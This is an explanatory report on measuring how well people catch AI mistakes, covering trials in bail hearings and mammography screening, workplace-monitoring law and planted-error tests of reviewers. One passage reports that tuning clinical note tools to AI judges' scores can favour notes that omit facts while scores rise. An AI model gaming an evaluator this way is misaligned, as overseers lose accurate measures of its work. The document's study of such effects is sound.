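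*Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) describes ways to measure this risk before an update goes live. In its illustration, the original model classifies 9 of 11 patients correctly and the updated one classifies 10 correctly. But the updated model misclassifies one of the 9 patients that the original got right, a patient about whom clinicians had learned to trust the model, so an existing measure gives it a compatibility score of 8/9.

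That measure depends on where the hospital sets the threshold between high and low risk, and clinicians often use a model only to decide who is more urgent. Ötles and colleagues therefore count pairs of patients, one who had the outcome and one who did not. The original model ranks 26 of 30 such pairs correctly, and the update ranks 28 correctly. The update keeps 25 of the original model's 26 correct rankings, so its score is 25/26. They also changed training to penalise updates for losing correct rankings. On intensive-care records, this raised the score by 0.019 without a significant loss of accuracy.

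The improvement is small, and no clinicians took part, so we don't know whether they would have noticed it. The measure also counts every new error equally. For the insurer, a new error in a storm claim would do less harm than one in a theft claim, because the handler still checks storm claims. The insurer would have to know the handler's habits as well as both models to see that difference.

### Hiding the AI's output at random

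Outcomes are much more informative if the organisation randomises who sees the AI's output. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) applies a method for this to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release someone on a signature or demand cash bail. A risk-scoring system uses the person's age and criminal history to recommend one or the other. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases. In the rest, the researchers recorded it without showing it to the judge.

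Labels are selective here too. A mistake is visible if the judge releases someone who then misses court or commits a crime, but not if the judge demands cash bail from someone who would have caused no trouble.

Assigning cases by lottery avoids this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases. Without the score, the judge releases 750 people, of whom 600 behave and 150 do not. With the score, the judge again releases 750, but 620 behave and 130 do not, so there are 20 fewer bad releases. Because the lottery assigned cases at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave if released. The judge released 20 more of them in the second group, so about 20 fewer must have faced needless bail. Total errors have therefore fallen by about 40 per 1,000, although nobody knows the total for either group.

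The method can thus measure the difference between the person alone and the person with AI, but it gives only a range for the AI alone. When the score recommends release and the judge demands bail, nobody sees what would have happened after release, so the calculation has to allow for the best and worst cases. The range narrows as the judge and the AI agree more often. The method can also cover an AI system that was not in the experiment, if researchers can find out what it would have recommended in each case.

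In the 1,891 cases analysed so far, the judge went against the score's recommendation about 30% of the time without seeing it and 24% of the time after seeing it. Seeing the score therefore changed some of the judge's decisions but did not reduce mistakes. This could mean that the score was poor or that the judge used it badly. The third comparison, between the score alone and the judge, helps to decide which. The score alone tended to do worse, mainly because following it would have meant requiring bail from more people who would have caused no trouble. Relying on it more would probably not have helped. A large language model in the judge's place also did worse than the judge.

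These are interim results about a simple score, so we can infer little from them about current AI tools. The method also requires that the defendant not learn whether the judge saw the score, since that might directly affect the defendant's behaviour, and that seeing the score in one case not influence the judge in the next. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this second condition more plausible, but users of an everyday tool learn from one case to the next. The method counts only a wrong guess about what would follow release as a mistake, and ignores whether bail would have prevented any harm.

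### Users who change during the trial

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, and found that only 51 dealt with users changing as they gained experience. They propose measuring four effects, which are easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose claims handlers send the following numbers of wrong letters per 1,000:

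- 100 if they have never had the tool
- 60 on the first day they have it
- 80 after a year of using it
- 120 if it disappears for a day after that year

The *immediate effect* is the change when someone first gets the tool, here 40 fewer wrong letters. The *habituation effect* compares experienced users with first-day users, and here it adds 20 wrong letters. These sum to the *global effect*, a reduction of 20 wrong letters, which is what the insurer gains by giving everyone the tool. The *skilling effect* compares people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it, and here it also adds 20 wrong letters.

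If the insurer hid drafts at random after that year, it would compare 80 wrong letters with 120 and conclude that the tool prevents 40. The true gain is 20, because the tool has also made the handlers worse at working without it. The Polish colonoscopy researchers suspected a similar distortion in earlier trials of polyp-detection software. In mathematical examples, Wang and Baiocchi show that randomising by case gives biased answers when users grow too trusting, tire of alerts, or gradually learn how far to trust the tool.

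| What the organisation randomises | What it can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases show the AI's output | The effect of the output on similar cases | Users carry habits from one case to the next |
| Which users get the tool | The effect of having the tool, including changes in habits | It can't separate first-day effects from later ones |
| Which sites get the tool, or when each site starts | The effect on a whole workplace, including what colleagues teach each other | There are usually few sites, and they differ in other ways |
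| When each user starts and stops | Immediate, habituation and skilling effects | It needs more users for the same precision |

Wang and Baiocchi recommend the last of these designs, in which some people have the tool throughout, some never have it, some get it at staggered dates, and some start with it and lose it at staggered dates. Researchers can measure the immediate effect from people who start late and the skilling effect from people who have just stopped. Random start dates also help them account for events that affect everyone. If Poland's four colonoscopy centres had received their software at random times far enough apart, researchers could have compared centres with and without it during the same busy winter.

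This design assumes that users do not influence one another, which is doubtful in an open-plan claims office, where a handler can warn colleagues about a bad kind of draft. Randomising whole offices avoids that problem, but an insurer with four offices has only four units to compare. Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the algorithm stays fixed and recommends a single decision, assumptions that do not hold for many uses of language models.

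### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest test of a whole workflow among the studies described here is a trial in Swedish breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the full results for 105,934 women randomly assigned between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system sent each mammogram to one radiologist or two, and then helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

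The main outcome was *interval cancer*, meaning breast cancer that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. This does much to solve the problem of missing outcomes, because doctors can still diagnose a cancer that both the AI and the radiologists overlooked.

| Result | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
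| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to show that interval cancers would be at most 20% more common with AI. They were 12% less common, with a confidence interval from 35% less to 18% more. The upper end is just under the 20% limit, so the new workflow passed the test, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. The workflow did find a significantly larger share of cancers at screening, and radiologists did less reading.

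The rise in sensitivity came mostly from extra detections. The published rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, while interval cancers fell only from about 93 to 82. Some of the additional cancers may have been slow-growing ones that the next screening would have found, or that would never have caused harm, but it would take longer follow-up to tell.

This is excellent evidence for a health service choosing between these two ways of working, even without knowing which part improved the results. Knowing which part did so matters when another hospital gets worse results. The AI may have ranked the mammograms well, its marks may have drawn attention to cancers that readers would have missed, or the radiologists may have read more carefully because they had fewer images to read. The trial changed all three together. Separating their effects would have required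 further groups, such as one where the AI allocated readers but marked nothing, and another where the AI decided alone.

The results also don't show how using AI affected the radiologists. The trial randomised women, so any radiologist who read for both groups could have carried habits from one to the other. If using AI had made these radiologists worse at reading without it, the control group would have done worse and the AI workflow would have looked better than it was. Nothing in the results suggests that this happened, but they can't rule it out.

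### Tools that change every month

Nearly five years passed between the first woman joining the Swedish trial and its full results. A vendor that updates its tool monthly would have released more than fifty versions in that time, so an organisation could reasonably object that the product a trial tested no longer exists by the time the trial ends. Trials are also expensive, and the JAMA summit report warned that measuring health outcomes can cost more than developing a tool.

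This is a strong objection to trials with slow, rare outcomes, but a much weaker one to trials of ordinary office work. Interval cancers affect fewer than two women in 1,000 and can take two years to appear. Wrong letters are far more common, and a senior handler can identify one the same day. To distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 5.8% by the usual statistical standards, the insurer would need about 640 claims in each group, which would take less than six weeks at 1,000 claims a month. Distinguishing 2% from 1% would take about 2,300 claims in each group and nearly five months, so trials take longer when errors are rarer. Most of the effort goes into checking, because a senior handler has to decide each claim without knowing which group it came from.

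Not every update needs a new trial. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) propose that the evidence required for a change should depend on how much harm it could do, how many patients it reaches, how closely clinicians oversee it and how quickly the hospital could reverse it. For a narrow, low-risk change, assessors could compare the old and new versions on stored cases without knowing which is which, and the hospital could then watch the rollout. A broad, high-risk change that is hard to reverse would need a test in the actual workflow. The proposal covers changes made on the advice of *AI judges*, models that grade another AI system's output, but the reasoning applies to other updates too. A comparison on stored cases leaves out the user, however. The insurer's switch from storm errors to theft errors would pass easily, so it would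 also be useful to count the cases that only the new version gets wrong.

Abou Mrad and colleagues explain why it is risky to replace trials with AI judges, even though the judges can grade thousands of outputs quickly. In one study they cite, AI judges were little better than chance at telling a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. If a team keeps whichever version such a judge scores highest, it may select for notes that leave things out, while the scores go on rising. As with the 40% risk, acting on a measurement changes the thing it was supposed to measure. The judge's verdicts can also depend on how its instructions are worded. In an audit of three commercial note-writing tools, rewording the instructions raised the share of suspected errors the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

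A trial can also include the updates. If some offices receive each new version as it comes out and others work without the tool, the insurer learns whether subscribing to this vendor's product helps over the year. It doesn't learn which version helped, or why, but each year it usually has to decide only whether to renew the contract.

Without a trial, there is often very little measurement. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI health care tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. A cheaper option than a trial is to keep hiding the AI's output in a small random share of cases, where this is safe. At 5%, the insurer would have 50 such claims a month. With an error rate near 10%, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way, too wide to judge one month's update. If forty insurers pooled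 their results, they would have 2,000 claims and a margin of about 1.3 points. However, the pooled figure would be an average across insurers, so it could look good even if the handlers at one of them had stopped reading the drafts.

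## Legal, social and organisational limits on watching users

To find out which handlers have stopped reading the drafts, and to help them, the insurer has to examine the handlers' work and know whose it is. Its software already stores the names, and a senior colleague can supply the correct decisions, so the insurer could calculate a catch rate for everyone on the team. But the law may restrict this, staff may resist it, and managers may prefer not to know the results.

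### Data protection and consultation

A handler's catch rate is information about an identifiable person, so in the EU the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers it. An employer needs a specific purpose for collecting such data and may collect only what that purpose requires. Monitoring is *necessary* if no less intrusive method would achieve the purpose, and *proportionate* if the benefit justifies the intrusion. If the insurer wants to know whether handlers catch wrong refusals, rereading twenty of each person's files would probably pass both tests. Filming their eyes all day would probably fail the first, because rereading files shows more about the mistakes and less about the person.

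Expectations in the UK are similar. According to a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker, *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026), the data regulator stresses necessity, transparency and accountability in its guidance on monitoring. Acas, the public body that advises on employment relations, emphasises consulting staff before monitoring starts.

Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* points out that an employer can satisfy the GDPR and still set unreasonable targets or put staff under too much pressure. It argues for collective bargaining, on the grounds that hearing about a system shortly before it arrives gives workers no real influence. It cites an OECD experiment in three German manufacturing firms, where talks between workers, managers and works councils (elected staff bodies) could produce designs that were better for job quality and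 kept the productivity gains. This finding rests on a judgement of the designs, so it is weaker evidence than results from using them.

EU law on this may change soon. The European Commission has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act, and The Brussels Times' *Labour exploitation and AI oversight targeted in EU's push* reports that its 2026 consultation covered limits on excessive monitoring. In early December, ABC Color's *Los sindicatos europeos piden aplazar la Ley de Empleos de Calidad* (2026) reported that the European Trade Union Confederation wanted the proposal delayed. The confederation objected to a leaked draft that would let employers use AI to monitor workers for fatigue or stress in high-risk situations, to protect them or others. Its general secretary, Esther Lynch, said that employers could already keep people safe without such invasive methods, and that workers might have no right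 to see the data.

This disagreement is difficult for a hospital because a fatigue detector could warn of a tired radiologist before she missed a cancer, but it monitors her body. Tracking her catch rate instead would involve only her work and reveal the problem only afterwards.

### When monitoring staff is high-risk under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes some systems for managing staff as *high-risk*. Employers may still use them, but extra requirements apply, including human oversight. The listed uses include to "monitor and evaluate" workers' performance and behaviour. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) says that either monitoring or evaluating is enough, whether or not the results affect anyone's pay. Performance includes the quality of work as well as the quantity. An AI system that estimated each handler's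 catch rate for her manager would therefore be high-risk.

The category covers only AI systems, and the draft guidelines leave some of those out. Applied to the claims office, they suggest the following:

| What the insurer sets up | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| AI grades each handler's reviews and sends the grades to her manager | High-risk |
| AI warns the handler, and nobody else, that she may have missed something | Not high-risk, if the insurer doesn't design it to make her work faster |
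| AI logs decisions only because another law requires a log | Not high-risk, until the insurer also uses the log to assess staff |
| A senior colleague rereads twenty files from each handler | Not covered, because no AI system does the monitoring |

The Act probably doesn't cover a simple count of overrides either, because it doesn't apply to all software that helps manage people. The GDPR still applies to the count and to the senior colleague's notes.

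The draft also excludes systems that an employer uses purely for medical or safety reasons. A hospital might argue that software that looks for cancers its radiologists missed qualifies for this exclusion, because its purpose is to protect patients. Even if that argument succeeded, the hospital would lose the exclusion once it used the results in appraisals.

Another exemption covers minor tasks, such as compiling attendance records into a monthly report. According to Faegre Drinker, it doesn't apply to profiling, which includes automated processing that evaluates someone's performance at work. A ranking of handlers by catch rate would almost certainly count as profiling.

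Giving a manager the final say doesn't change a tool's classification under the AI Act. Mondaq's *Workplace AI* explains that human involvement can affect whether California's rules on automated decision-making cover a tool. If a manager reads a handler's score and then decides for herself whether to warn the handler, that could help keep the tool outside the Californian rules, but the same tool would still be high-risk in Dublin. One problem with the Californian approach is that a manager can approve a score as automatically as a handler approves a draft.

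The guidelines are still in draft, and the EU has postponed the high-risk duties for workplace systems until 2 December 2027. Until then, an insurer that wants to measure its reviewers must comply mainly with data-protection and employment law.

### How monitoring affects the people being monitored

*AI Systems at Work* (Karimova, 2026), a working paper from the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO), treats intrusive surveillance as a psychosocial risk, meaning something in how work is designed or managed that makes stress more likely. It cites a US survey of 1,273 workers. Of those who said their employer monitored their productivity electronically all the time, 46% agreed that they worked too fast, compared with 15% of those whose employers never did. Among the constantly monitored workers, 53% also felt anxious at work all or some of the time.

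If monitoring makes reviewers hurry, it could lower the catch rate it is supposed to protect. However, the survey can't show that monitoring caused the hurry, since employers may monitor most closely in jobs that were already fast, such as warehouse picking. The survey also covered productivity, and checking for mistakes may affect speed differently. A handler has a reason to read faster if her manager counts her files, but to slow down if a senior colleague checks twenty of them for mistakes.

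European evidence has the same limits. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* found that workers whose performance was monitored by algorithms generally reported more job strain. Monitored workers who reported strain were more likely to report exhaustion and conflict between work and family, and were less engaged.

The harm may depend on where people work. In *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026) studied digital monitoring and algorithmic management across the EU. Some forms were associated with less autonomy and more intense work, but almost only in central and eastern member states. In western ones, the results were generally neutral. The researchers attribute the difference to labour market institutions. That would support the case for consultation, though these countries also differ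 in their industries and wages.

Monitoring can also damage trust. TechRadar's *Almost all workers want their employers to legally have to disclose* reports on a survey of 8,000 workers by Owl Labs, a company that sells video-meeting equipment. Of those surveyed, 58% believed that their employer used AI to monitor staff, and 82% wanted the law to require disclosure. Some of the 58% may be wrong, but a handler who believes the insurer times her has the same reason to rush whether or not it does.

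There is less evidence on evasion. Social Europe warns that workers may resist or circumvent systems that management imposes, but offers no measurements. In the clearest case so far, staff gamed Amazon's informal ranking, but they inflated how much they used AI, not how well they checked it.

### The case for measuring reviewers

Karimova's paper deliberately leaves out the benefits of AI at work, so it can't settle whether the benefits of monitoring outweigh its drawbacks. The European Commission accepts that supervision is part of any employment relationship, and that employers may legitimately want to raise productivity, protect property or keep a workplace safe. In a survey of 6,047 managers that Karimova cites, 90% of those in the US, and between 76% and 81% in four European countries, worked for firms with at least one software tool that instructs, monitors or evaluates staff.

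Patients have a stronger claim than employers do. A woman whose mammogram is read by one radiologist with AI cannot tell whether the radiologist looked closely or accepted the AI's answer. She is the one harmed if the radiologist missed a cancer, yet nobody asked her to join the negotiations over monitoring. Her interest is also fairly narrow. She needs the hospital to know how often its radiologists miss cancers, which doesn't require recording their keystrokes or reading their messages.

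Careful staff may benefit too, because only an accuracy check can distinguish them from colleagues who change as many drafts at random. If wrong letters increase after an update, a handler with a record of her catch rate can show that she works as well as before and that the model got worse. These arguments support checking the quality of decisions much more than they support the timing and tracking that most of the evidence on stress is about.

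### Team figures and individual figures

An employer can protect its staff by reporting results only for groups, but a group's average can hide a serious problem. Suppose ten handlers each review 1,000 drafts, and the model got 10% of them wrong. Nine handlers are as careful as the one in the first example, so each sends 58 wrong letters. The tenth signs every letter without reading it and sends 100 wrong ones. The team's error rate is 6.2%, compared with 5.8% if all ten had been careful.

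| What the insurer compares | Error rates | Claims to check on each side |
|---|---|---|
| The tenth handler with a careful one | 10% and 5.8% | About 640 |
| The whole team before and after she stopped reading | 6.2% and 5.8% | About 50,000 |

By the usual statistical standards, the insurer would have to check nearly eighty times as many claims to notice the change in the team's figure. Even then, it wouldn't know whether one person had stopped reading, which calls for a conversation with that person, or everyone had become slightly less careful, which calls for a change to the screen or the workload.

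Individual figures can mislead as well, because each is based on few mistakes. If a handler's true catch rate is 60% and a senior colleague finds 20 wrong drafts among the files she reviewed, she will usually have caught between 8 and 16 of them, so her measured rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80% by chance. In a team of ten equally good handlers, the lowest scorer would typically have caught only eight or nine. An insurer that warned the lowest scorer each month would therefore be warning people mostly for bad luck.

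Group averages don't hide individual results when the group is small. If two radiologists cover the night shift, each can work out the other's result from the average, and if only one does, the average is that person's own result. An employer can set a minimum group size, but it then gets no figures for the night shift, when tired people work with little help.

One compromise is to show each person their own results and give managers only the team's. The European Commission gives the example of a courier company whose AI detects possible labelling mistakes and informs only the employee in charge, which keeps the system out of the high-risk category. The employee could learn from their mistakes without fearing for their job. This compromise does little about an employee who has stopped caring, so an employer might also agree in advance that a poor team result allows someone outside management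 to look at individual files.

### Keeping safety checks apart from discipline

Another protection is to show names to the people who study errors but not to those who decide on pay and dismissal. Some rules already distinguish between purposes for monitoring. Karimova describes a 2024 Australian code of practice that lists intrusive surveillance as a workplace hazard. Tracking a company vehicle by GPS can count as intrusive if the employer does it to judge the driver's performance, but the code distinguishes this from tracking for safety, even though the tracker and the data may be identical.

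Aviation has a working model of confidential reporting. American pilots can report their own mistakes to the space agency NASA, which removes their names, instead of to the regulator that licenses them. A similar scheme for AI users would collect the mistakes they noticed but leave out most of those due to automation bias, because a handler who misses a wrong draft usually doesn't know it. Someone else would still have to check a sample of the work to find those mistakes.

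There is little direct evidence that team-level reporting or a separation from discipline makes AI oversight better. The German experiment and the differences between EU countries suggest that involving staff can reduce the harm from monitoring, but neither measured catch rates. Staff also have to believe the separation is real, and Amazon's experience suggests that this belief is hard to achieve. An insurer could test the idea by giving some offices a separate safety team and comparing their wrong letters with those of other offices, though it would need more than a handful of offices to learn much.

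### Who is supposed to do the monitoring

Even where law and staff allow monitoring, an organisation may have nobody to do it. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 experts, mostly in the US, about what happens to hospital AI after it goes into use. They were ten specialists in clinical informatics (which deals with a hospital's data and software), five experts in law or ethics, three computer scientists and three clinicians. Nearly all discussed drift or other ways models go wrong, but the researchers found no well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining a model. One chief informatics officer recalled that five years earlier nobody had monitored anything, and that the first improvement was to check once a year.

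The people interviewed tended to think that monitoring was someone else's job:

- A machine learning researcher said that making sure deployment goes well was probably not a researcher's role.
- Hospital IT departments seemed a natural choice, but the computer scientists who discussed them thought they were too busy keeping old systems running.
- That left clinicians, whom hospitals often treat as the last safeguard.

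Owens and colleagues argue that clinicians lack both expertise in AI models and the capacity to assess how well one performs. A legal expert compared relying on clinicians to sending a whole football team off the field except the goalkeeper. A clinician also sees too few cases to notice a pattern. In one participant's hypothetical example, a nurse notices that a tool worked badly for a middle-aged Muslim woman. Another nurse had noticed something similar the year before, and a third case follows months later, but each looks like a one-off because nobody connects them.

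Mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time in these conditions. One computer scientist described a hospital laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher happened to notice that the data made no sense. Staff turnover also makes mistakes harder to catch, because engineers who have learned how a model behaves often leave for better-paid jobs.

All this concerns monitoring the model, which is easier than monitoring the people who use it. A hospital where nobody checks whether the software still works is unlikely to know how often its clinicians catch the software's mistakes. Making clinicians responsible for measuring this would also be awkward, because they would be assessing themselves.

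Some participants suggested borrowing from laboratory medicine. American hospital laboratories have to check tests locally even after the national regulator has approved them, and each appoints a director who is responsible for this and faces inspections. The same arrangement could make one named person responsible for a whole AI workflow, including its users. The study doesn't test this proposal.

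### Why an institution may prefer not to know

Owens and colleagues think the gap is partly deliberate. They draw on the sociologist Linsey McGoey's idea of *strategic ignorance*, in which an organisation benefits from not finding something out. Courts don't always hold an institution liable for harms it says it never knew about, so a hospital may reduce its legal risk by not looking for failures.

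The interviews support part of this explanation. Participants said that people in the field know about bias and drift but go ahead because they are afraid of being left behind, which explains why hospitals put new tools before maintenance. The claim that hospitals avoid monitoring to escape liability comes more from earlier research than from what participants reported about their own employers. The sample was also small. The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and referrals, and everyone they interviewed did some academic research, so the sample may have missed people who run routine monitoring at ordinary hospitals.

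Still, measuring errors could create legal exposure. Suppose the insurer audits 100 of the month's 1,000 letters and finds six wrong. It can correct those six, but the result implies that about 54 of the other 900 are wrong too, and it doesn't know which. Before the audit, it could say that it had no reason to doubt them. Now it has to either reread 900 files or leave customers with decisions, some of which it knows are probably wrong. If one of those customers sues, the audit may become evidence.

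Individual records further increase a hospital's legal risk. If a hospital knows that a radiologist catches only 10% of the AI's mistakes and keeps her on the same work without help, a patient's lawyer has a much better case than if the hospital had never measured her performance. The patient would still have to prove that the error caused the harm. A legal expert in the interviews expected this to be difficult, because patients are already ill and it is hard to tell what better care would have changed.

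Not measuring also creates a legal risk, since a court could decide that a careful hospital would have checked. A record can help the defence if it shows that the hospital found a problem and quickly fixed it. The balance depends on the country and the type of organisation. Under a 2005 US federal law, for example, some of the safety analyses that hospitals share with registered patient safety organisations can't be used in lawsuits. The law doesn't protect the patient's medical record, but it gives hospitals less reason to avoid measuring. It doesn't cover an insurer's claims department, so the insurer's lawyers might advise against an audit that its customers would want.

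## Testing reviewers with planted errors

An insurer that is nervous about auditing its customers' letters can instead test its handlers by slipping a few drafts it knows to be wrong in among the real ones and counting how many each handler corrects. Because the insurer made the mistakes itself, it knows the right answers from the start and doesn't have to wait for an appeal. The share a handler corrects estimates her catch rate, which can't be calculated from the software's logs. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to suggestions for testing radar operators and industrial inspectors, which the psychologist Donald Broadbent mentioned in 1964.

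### From choosing the errors to taking them out

The planted mistakes should resemble the ones the model makes. Appeals and past audits supply some real examples, but only of mistakes that somebody noticed, so the hardest ones will be missing and staff will have to write others. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tested an AI reviewer on financial drafts, used figures from the wrong period or company and figures with two digits swapped. The insurer could quote last year's policy limit, or change £1,850 to £1,580. The insurer should also vary where the mistakes appear. In that test, the AI reviewer caught about a third of the wrong figures when it could look up one line of the accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine.

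Planted errors can easily be too obvious. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers put 100 errors into scientific papers, and AI models found the first set so easily that the test was useless. Better errors often came from deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. Similarly, a claims draft could leave out an exclusion clause, so that nothing on the page looks wrong.

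Someone else should then check that each planted error is a real error. In *Tampered ML* (2026), experts saw an original experiment and an altered version side by side and chose the sounder one. They learned what the flaw was only after choosing, and then judged whether it was fair and consequential. A senior handler could do the same with pairs of drafts, which would weed out "mistakes" that are matters of opinion. It also helps to grade the errors as subtle, clear or blatant, as *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) does. An overall catch rate means little unless the mix of grades is known, because a handler may catch nearly every blatant error and hardly any subtle ones.

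The insurer then attaches each wrong draft to a copy of a closed claim, with a new name and new dates, and adds it to the queue at a random time. The software records any changes the handler makes to the draft. If she rewords the greeting but leaves the wrong sum, that doesn't count as a catch.

Removing planted errors matters most, because one that escapes is a mistake the insurer made on purpose. The software has to hold back the letter and the payment even if the handler signs, and keep the invented claim out of the accounts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, did this with mammograms in a working hospital. They gave the test cases fictitious names and numbers and prevented them from being officially interpreted. A radiologist learned that a case was a test only if she tried to file a final abnormal report. The insurer could tell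 its handler that a claim was a test right after she signs, so she can learn from a miss while she still remembers the file.

Planted errors measure only the catch rate. A senior colleague can measure the false override rate by rereading the real drafts that the handler changed, since these include every good draft she spoiled.

### Airport baggage screening

Airports have the longest record of doing this during live work. *Threat image projection* adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, she inspects the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff examine the bag further. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported the US aviation regulator's plan to introduce the system. The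 regulator hoped it would make screeners more diligent while recording their responses.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), is the largest study of whether the scores reflect how well screeners detect real threats. It covers about 1.2 million projected images and 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The system aimed to add a threat to 2.9% of bags. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more projected threats also did better in the covert tests, and a score one standard deviation higher was associated with almost 50% higher odds of passing. But screeners found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, which was lower than their detection rate for projected threats. The scores are therefore better for comparing screeners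 than for predicting how many real weapons they would find.

Projected threats can also show whether detection changes during a shift. *Newsletter 19* (2018) from CASRA, a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes a study in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high, and fell faster as the shift went on.

Some of the images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. About 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of images of bags. In a follow-up, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), screeners found threats more easily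 when the threats were badly aligned with the other contents. The effect on the airport's figures was small, though. The researchers estimate that the miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7% without these images.

Familiarity with the test pictures may be a bigger problem. Buser and colleagues found that scores rose over the four years until many screeners scored near the maximum and were hard to tell apart. Screeners may have become more skilled, or may have learned to recognize the pictures, of which the airport replaced at least 10% a year. The data can't separate these explanations. They also contain no usable count of false alarms, because screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid.

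A screener who has only ever seen fictional threats may relax when the system tells her that a suspicious item isn't one of them, even though the item could then be real. The same weakness would carry over to an office. The machines in this study also had no automated explosive detection, so the results are about people searching unaided, and checking an AI's answer may be a different skill.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

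People find a smaller share of targets when targets are rare (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005, *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*). Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite an artificial baggage task in which people missed four times as many targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) showed that the effect also occurs in trained staff. The rarity of each particular target seems to matter as well as the rarity of targets in general. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

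The hospital study measured the effect during real work. Over nine months, Evans and colleagues added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% on average. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible to people who expected to see cancer. The radiologists also raised more false alarms in the laboratory (27% against 20%), though that difference wasn't statistically significant.

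Besides the frequency of cancer, the two settings differed in that nobody's treatment depended on the laboratory readings. That should have made the radiologists more careful in the clinic, not less.

To measure how its handler performs in ordinary work, the insurer therefore has to keep planted errors about as rare as real ones, so they accumulate slowly.

### How many planted errors are enough

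If a handler's true catch rate is d and she meets n planted errors, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(d(1 − d)/n)

If a reviewer's true catch rate is 60%, the margin of error in estimating it is about 14 percentage points either way with 50 planted errors, and about 7 with 200. Halving the margin takes four times as many planted errors.

| Cases a day | Share planted | Working days to meet 50 | Working days to meet 200 |
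|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 50 | 200 |
| 100 | 3% | 17 | 67 |
| 50 | 1% | 100 | 400 |
| 50 | 3% | 33 | 133 |

If 1% of cases contain planted errors, a reviewer who checks 100 cases a day sees one planted error a day and needs ten working weeks to see 50. At the same rate, the claims handler, who reads 50 drafts a day, needs about five months, and the vendor may have changed the model by then.

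A margin of 14 points matters a good deal when the insurer uses the result to estimate the number of wrong letters. Suppose the handler catches 30 of 50 planted errors. Last month she changed 78 real drafts, and a senior colleague confirms that 60 of them had been wrong. If she also catches 60% of real mistakes, about 100 drafts were wrong and she missed about 40. Adding the 18 good drafts she spoiled gives about 58 wrong letters. But her true catch rate could be between 46% and 74%, so the total could range from about 39 to 88.

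The calculation also assumes that planted and real mistakes are equally hard to catch. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes checking this by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the model's own errors by her miss rate on errors planted independently. If she misses 60% of the model's errors and 40% of the planted ones, the ratio is 1.5. Her 60 corrections would then imply that the model made 150 mistakes, of which she missed 90. To get the ratio, someone has to search a sample of real drafts for errors that nobody planted. This takes a lot of work, but doing it once would show how far to trust the test with planted errors.

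Judging individuals takes even more data. Buser and colleagues calculated how many projected threats each screener had to see before the scores became reliable. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, took 125 threats on average. Reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, which they recommend when a score affects someone's job, took 214 and 481. At one planted error a day, reaching 214 would take most of a working year. The hospital study planted only about eight cases per radiologist, including both cancers and normal mammograms, so it could describe the group's performance but not any individual's.

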